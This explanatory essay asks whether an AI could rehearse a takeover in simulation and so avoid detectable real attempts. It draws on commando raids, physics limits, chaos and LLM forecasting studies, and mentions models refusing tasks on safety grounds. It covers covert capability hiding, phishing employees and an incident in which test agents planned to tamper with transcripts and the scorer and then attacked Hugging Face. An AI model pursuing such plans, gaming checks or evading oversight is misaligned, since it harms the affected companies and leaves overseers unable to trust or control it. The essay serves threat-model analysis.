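A well-known parable about superintelligence imagines a humanity with an average IQ of 140 that receives a message from flickering stars. The humans stand for an AI, and the senders of the message for its developers. The message contains about four million bits, and the next one arrives ten years later. Scientists use the time to develop theories, and after a few messages they understand much of the physics of the senders' universe. The humans eventually discover that the senders think far more slowly. They pretend to be stupid, then trick one of the senders into building tiny machines that the humans control. For the senders, only three days have passed since they began to communicate.

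The parable suggests that an AI could learn a great deal from very little evidence if it thought fast enough and wasted none of it. One bit of evidence (the answer to a yes-or-no question) can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities on average, but twenty well-chosen bits are enough to pick out one possibility in a million.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "covert preparation phase", in which an AI works out a robust plan and may hide its growing abilities from its programmers. The AI acts openly only once it is strong enough not to need secrecy.

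The parable is fiction and assumes that the humans' simulated engineering works in the senders' world. Even so, its scientists cannot settle everything by thinking. The first message leaves them with two main theories, and they can reject one only when the second message contradicts it. But they get this evidence by waiting, without doing anything the senders might notice. An AI could similarly test its understanding of people by predicting tomorrow's news, and nobody would see its wrong predictions.

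### Practising on a replica

In May 1940, 69 German commandos landed gliders at Eben Emael, a huge Belgian fort with 650 soldiers. They gained a decisive advantage within five minutes, according to *Spec Ops*, William McRaven's study of eight such raids. McRaven, a US Navy SEAL who later commanded the unit that killed Osama bin Laden, lists repetition among six principles behind the raids' success.

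The commandos' leader, Rudolf Witzig, described the preparations to McRaven. The Objective Standard (2011) reports that the men practised until each could take off at night and land within 15 to 30 yards of his target. They also trained on similar but more difficult forts in Czechoslovakia. Markers at their practice airfield showed the layout of Eben Emael. The Objective Standard adds that Witzig had aerial photographs of the fort and blueprints from a German subcontractor who had helped build it. The Germans could learn from a bad landing at the airfield while losing only a little time and revealing nothing to the Belgians.

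American forces rehearsed the bin Laden raid on a mock-up of the compound. The Christian Science Monitor's *'No Easy Day'*, a summary of a participant's memoir, describes a dress rehearsal for senior officers two weeks before the mission. One of the helicopters still crashed during the real raid. The real compound had solid walls, which trapped the air that the rotors pushed down, but the mock-up had a chain-link fence in their place.

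Planners can also rehearse on an accurate model of a building and still be wrong about who is inside. McRaven's book calls the American raid on the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam the best modern example of a successful special operation. The raiders carried it out much as they had practised, but they freed nobody, because the North Vietnamese had moved the prisoners months earlier.

Skilled attackers can sometimes overcome problems they did not foresee. In 1941 the Italian frogman Luigi Durand de la Penne steered a manned torpedo under a British battleship in Alexandria. The torpedo sank into the mud and his partner lost consciousness, but McRaven writes that Durand de la Penne spent forty minutes moving it into position and completed the mission. An AI that could improvise this well would not need a perfect simulation.

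### Where rehearsal works

Rehearsal can replace real attempts if the attacker knows the rules, has an accurate model of the target and can tell whether a rehearsed attempt would have succeeded. The table starts with the domain that best meets these conditions.

| Domain | Does the attacker know the rules? | Can it copy the target? | Can it tell whether a rehearsal succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Completely | Exactly | Yes, the rules decide who won |
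| Software the attacker has a copy of | Almost completely | Exactly, except for private settings and passwords | Usually, within seconds |
| Engineering | Mostly | Approximately | Often only by building something |
| People and governments | Poorly | Hardly at all | Only by comparison with real behaviour |

DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than any human by playing about 44 million games against itself. It made all its early mistakes in these private games. An AI could practice on a copy of a computer system in nearly the same way, but the copy would not include the users and security staff of the working system.

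Even a poor simulation can spare an attacker some failed attempts by rejecting bad plans. Suppose that 1% of an attacker's plans would work, that its simulation approves 90% of those, and that each real attempt carries a 10% risk of a detection that ends the campaign. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding then depends on how many bad plans the simulation wrongly approves.

| Share of bad plans approved | Chance that an approved plan works | Chance of ever succeeding |
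|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 1% | 9% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 45% |
| 1% | 48% | 83% |

Even if a simulation catches 99% of bad plans, about half of the plans it approves are bad, because bad plans are so much more common than good ones. The table also assumes that the approved plans fail independently, which they won't if they all rely on the same mistake in the simulation, like the missing walls.

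A plan with several steps is limited by the step the attacker understands least. If four steps each have a 99% chance of working and the fifth, persuading an official, has a 20% chance, the whole plan has a 19% chance of working. An AI that is very good at simulating software may therefore gain little from that skill if it also has to win over an army.

### Knowing the laws of physics

In engineering, an attacker can know the rules and still be unable to use them. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a solid, but they can rarely solve it exactly. A small unit of salt crystal has 28 electrons, each with three coordinates. With ten possible values per coordinate, a full description needs 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

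Physicists therefore use approximations, which give up some accuracy to save time. Suppose a fast method takes one minute to simulate 100 electrons and about two years to simulate 10,000. A more accurate method would need 100 minutes for the smaller system and about 19,000 years for the larger one. In results from 2006, the more accurate method's predictions of the band gap, a property that determines the colour of an LED, were still wrong by 7% to 11% for some simple materials. Methods may have improved in the twenty years since then, but nothing guarantees that every such problem has a fast and accurate shortcut.

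Sceptics conclude that a takeover plan relying on new technology to work the first time probably contains at least one step that no AI could calculate well enough. The AI would then have to run experiments, which titotal points out could expose it.

One reply is that protein folding once looked just as hopeless. DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of many proteins well without solving the underlying equations. This is a good reason not to assume that AI can't solve a problem just because it can't do the exact calculation. But AlphaFold learned from the results of a great many real experiments, in which laboratories had measured protein structures over decades. An AI planning something nobody has done before would have no such record to learn from.

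An attacker can also choose an easier problem. If it needs a password that is the name of a stranger's cat, it can't work out the name from conversations that contain no clue to it, however long it thinks. But it may find a flaw in the login software that lets it in without the password. Proof that one plan won't work is weak evidence that the others will fail, especially if some of them use technology that already exists.

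### Ten more days of forecast

A system is *chaotic* if small errors in measuring it grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits what even an arbitrarily intelligent AI could predict. Its main example is the weather. Simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

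Suppose the error in a temperature forecast starts at 0.01 degrees and doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 10 degrees. Ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts about ten days. Extending it by ten days requires a starting error about a thousand times smaller, or 0.00001 degrees, and another ten days would require one about a million times smaller than the original. A more intelligent forecaster with the same thermometers can't avoid this limit, and no instrument can remove the uncertainty at the scale of atoms.

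Heninger and Johnson write that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If this affects the brain as a whole, an AI might not be able to predict how a particular person will respond to a message, which would make people harder to manipulate. They present this as plausible but unsettled.

Averages are often predictable even in chaotic systems. London will probably be warmer in July than in January, although nobody can forecast its weather for a given day next spring. Similarly, an AI attacker may know that 1% of employees fall for a deceptive email without knowing which ones. If it writes to a thousand of them, it is almost certain to deceive somebody. But each email is a real attempt, and any employee who isn't deceived could report it.

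One objection in the online discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* was that intelligence is mainly useful for acting, and that a good planner avoids plans that require predicting the unpredictable. For example, an expert pinball player can't calculate the ball's path far ahead, but can keep the ball where the flippers control it.

Planning could raise the chance of success by reducing the number of predictions a plan depends on. If a plan requires predicting five people's reactions, and the planner independently has an 80% chance of being right about each, the plan works 33% of the time. A version that depends on only one of those reactions works 80% of the time. Whether such a version exists depends on the goal, since a thief may need to fool only one guard, but someone who wants to govern a country needs many people to obey.

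Another reader argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, because a tiny push can have a large effect later. Others replied that an AI would have to keep watching and pushing, since it would lose control soon after it stopped. People who noticed could counteract the pushes, or make some of their decisions at random so that nobody could anticipate them. Each push is a real action that someone might detect, so steering brings back much of the risk that planning was supposed to remove.

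### How well models predict people

Models have become good at predicting the results of some studies of human behaviour. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans for economics studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments. The results became public only after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points, those errors would be 0.8 and 1.2 points. The models also tended to give wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict.

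Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* that the earlier GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 American survey experiments about as accurately as the combined forecasts of groups of people. However, it consistently overestimated the size of the effects. A planner with this bias would overestimate how well its persuasion works.

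A bid for power also depends on how groups and leaders decide. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated experiments on foreign-policy decisions with simulated people. Some groups discussed a choice as equals, and others advised a leader who made the final decision. The simulated groups, which mainly used the older GPT-4o, responded in the same direction as human groups in five of six comparisons. This is weak evidence, because random guessing would match at least five 11% of the time. The human participants were also strangers in online chatrooms, with no careers or lives at risk.

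People's actions are harder to predict than their stated beliefs. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small, older models to simulate the responses of 59,508 people in 62 countries to messages about climate change. The simulated answers were about as close to the real ones as those from simple statistical models trained on human data. But the errors in the predicted effects of the messages were about twice as large, and the worst errors concerned actions. Belief and action had a correlation of only 0.11 among real people, compared with 0.39 in one model's basic simulation.

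Li and Ji then chose the instructions that made the simulated answers most realistic. This made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. In the worst case, the error for actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. An attacker that judged its simulation by how realistic the simulated people seemed could make the same mistake, and might not find out until its real attempt failed.

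Training on more data from real people can improve a model's predictions of human behavior. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 past experiments. This training made their best model's predictions for new studies 26% closer to the real distribution of answers. As with AlphaFold, other people had already run the experiments, so there was plenty of data to train on. There is very little data on how officers respond to an AI that tries to take command of their army.

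Forecasting world events is probably closer to what a plotter needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares leading models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the comparison all date from 2024. The best human forecasters are often wrong about coups and wars, so even an AI that matched them could not safely skip real-world tests.

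Results in the natural sciences were much worse earlier in 2026. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models could predict the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Some did better than people, but the models were right only about 20% of the time, regardless of how confident they were. A planner can't use such unreliable confidence to decide which steps it still has to test.

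*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tests newer agents on experiments whose outcomes stay hidden until the agent has committed to a prediction. Two of the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, ended most of their runs by refusing for safety reasons, mainly on tasks in chemistry, biology and medicine. The developer of a hosted model can therefore hinder some rehearsals as well as real attempts, though doing so may also hinder honest scientists.

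### A belief nobody tested

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent days planning around a check that apparently did not exist. They could work out the flag (the hidden proof of success) for any task in their hacking test, but held back because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it.

Wijk and colleagues say the agents got this belief from reading the research paper about the test. The agents concluded that another AI would probably read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They described an agent that had already seen its flag as "poisoned", and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated simply by submitting the flags.

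The agents tested what was easy to test. One extracted the real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the flag they had calculated. But the scorer ran only after an agent had shut down, so no agent could see whether a calculated flag had passed, or test the belief that stopped them from using the one they had.

To get around the supposed check, they considered replacing the target program with an easier one, altering their transcripts and tampering with the scorer. Wijk and colleagues believe this work made up most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. The attack grew out of the same effort, and by that afternoon about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned it.

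Hundreds of agents shared their ideas, but thinking more did not correct the mistake. It led them from a quiet way of cheating to breaking into another company, which was much more likely to attract attention. Planning reduces visible failures only if the planner's beliefs about its target are roughly right, and an agent that can't safely test those beliefs may take greater risks if they are wrong.

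The investigators could reconstruct this reasoning because OpenAI had recorded it. Developers can therefore sometimes see the mistakes a model makes while planning, and if they read its reasoning they may discover a plan before the first attempt. Whoever pays for the computing time used by a large simulation may also ask about it. These safeguards are weaker if a model does part of its reasoning without writing it down, and they do not help against someone who runs a downloaded model on private computers.
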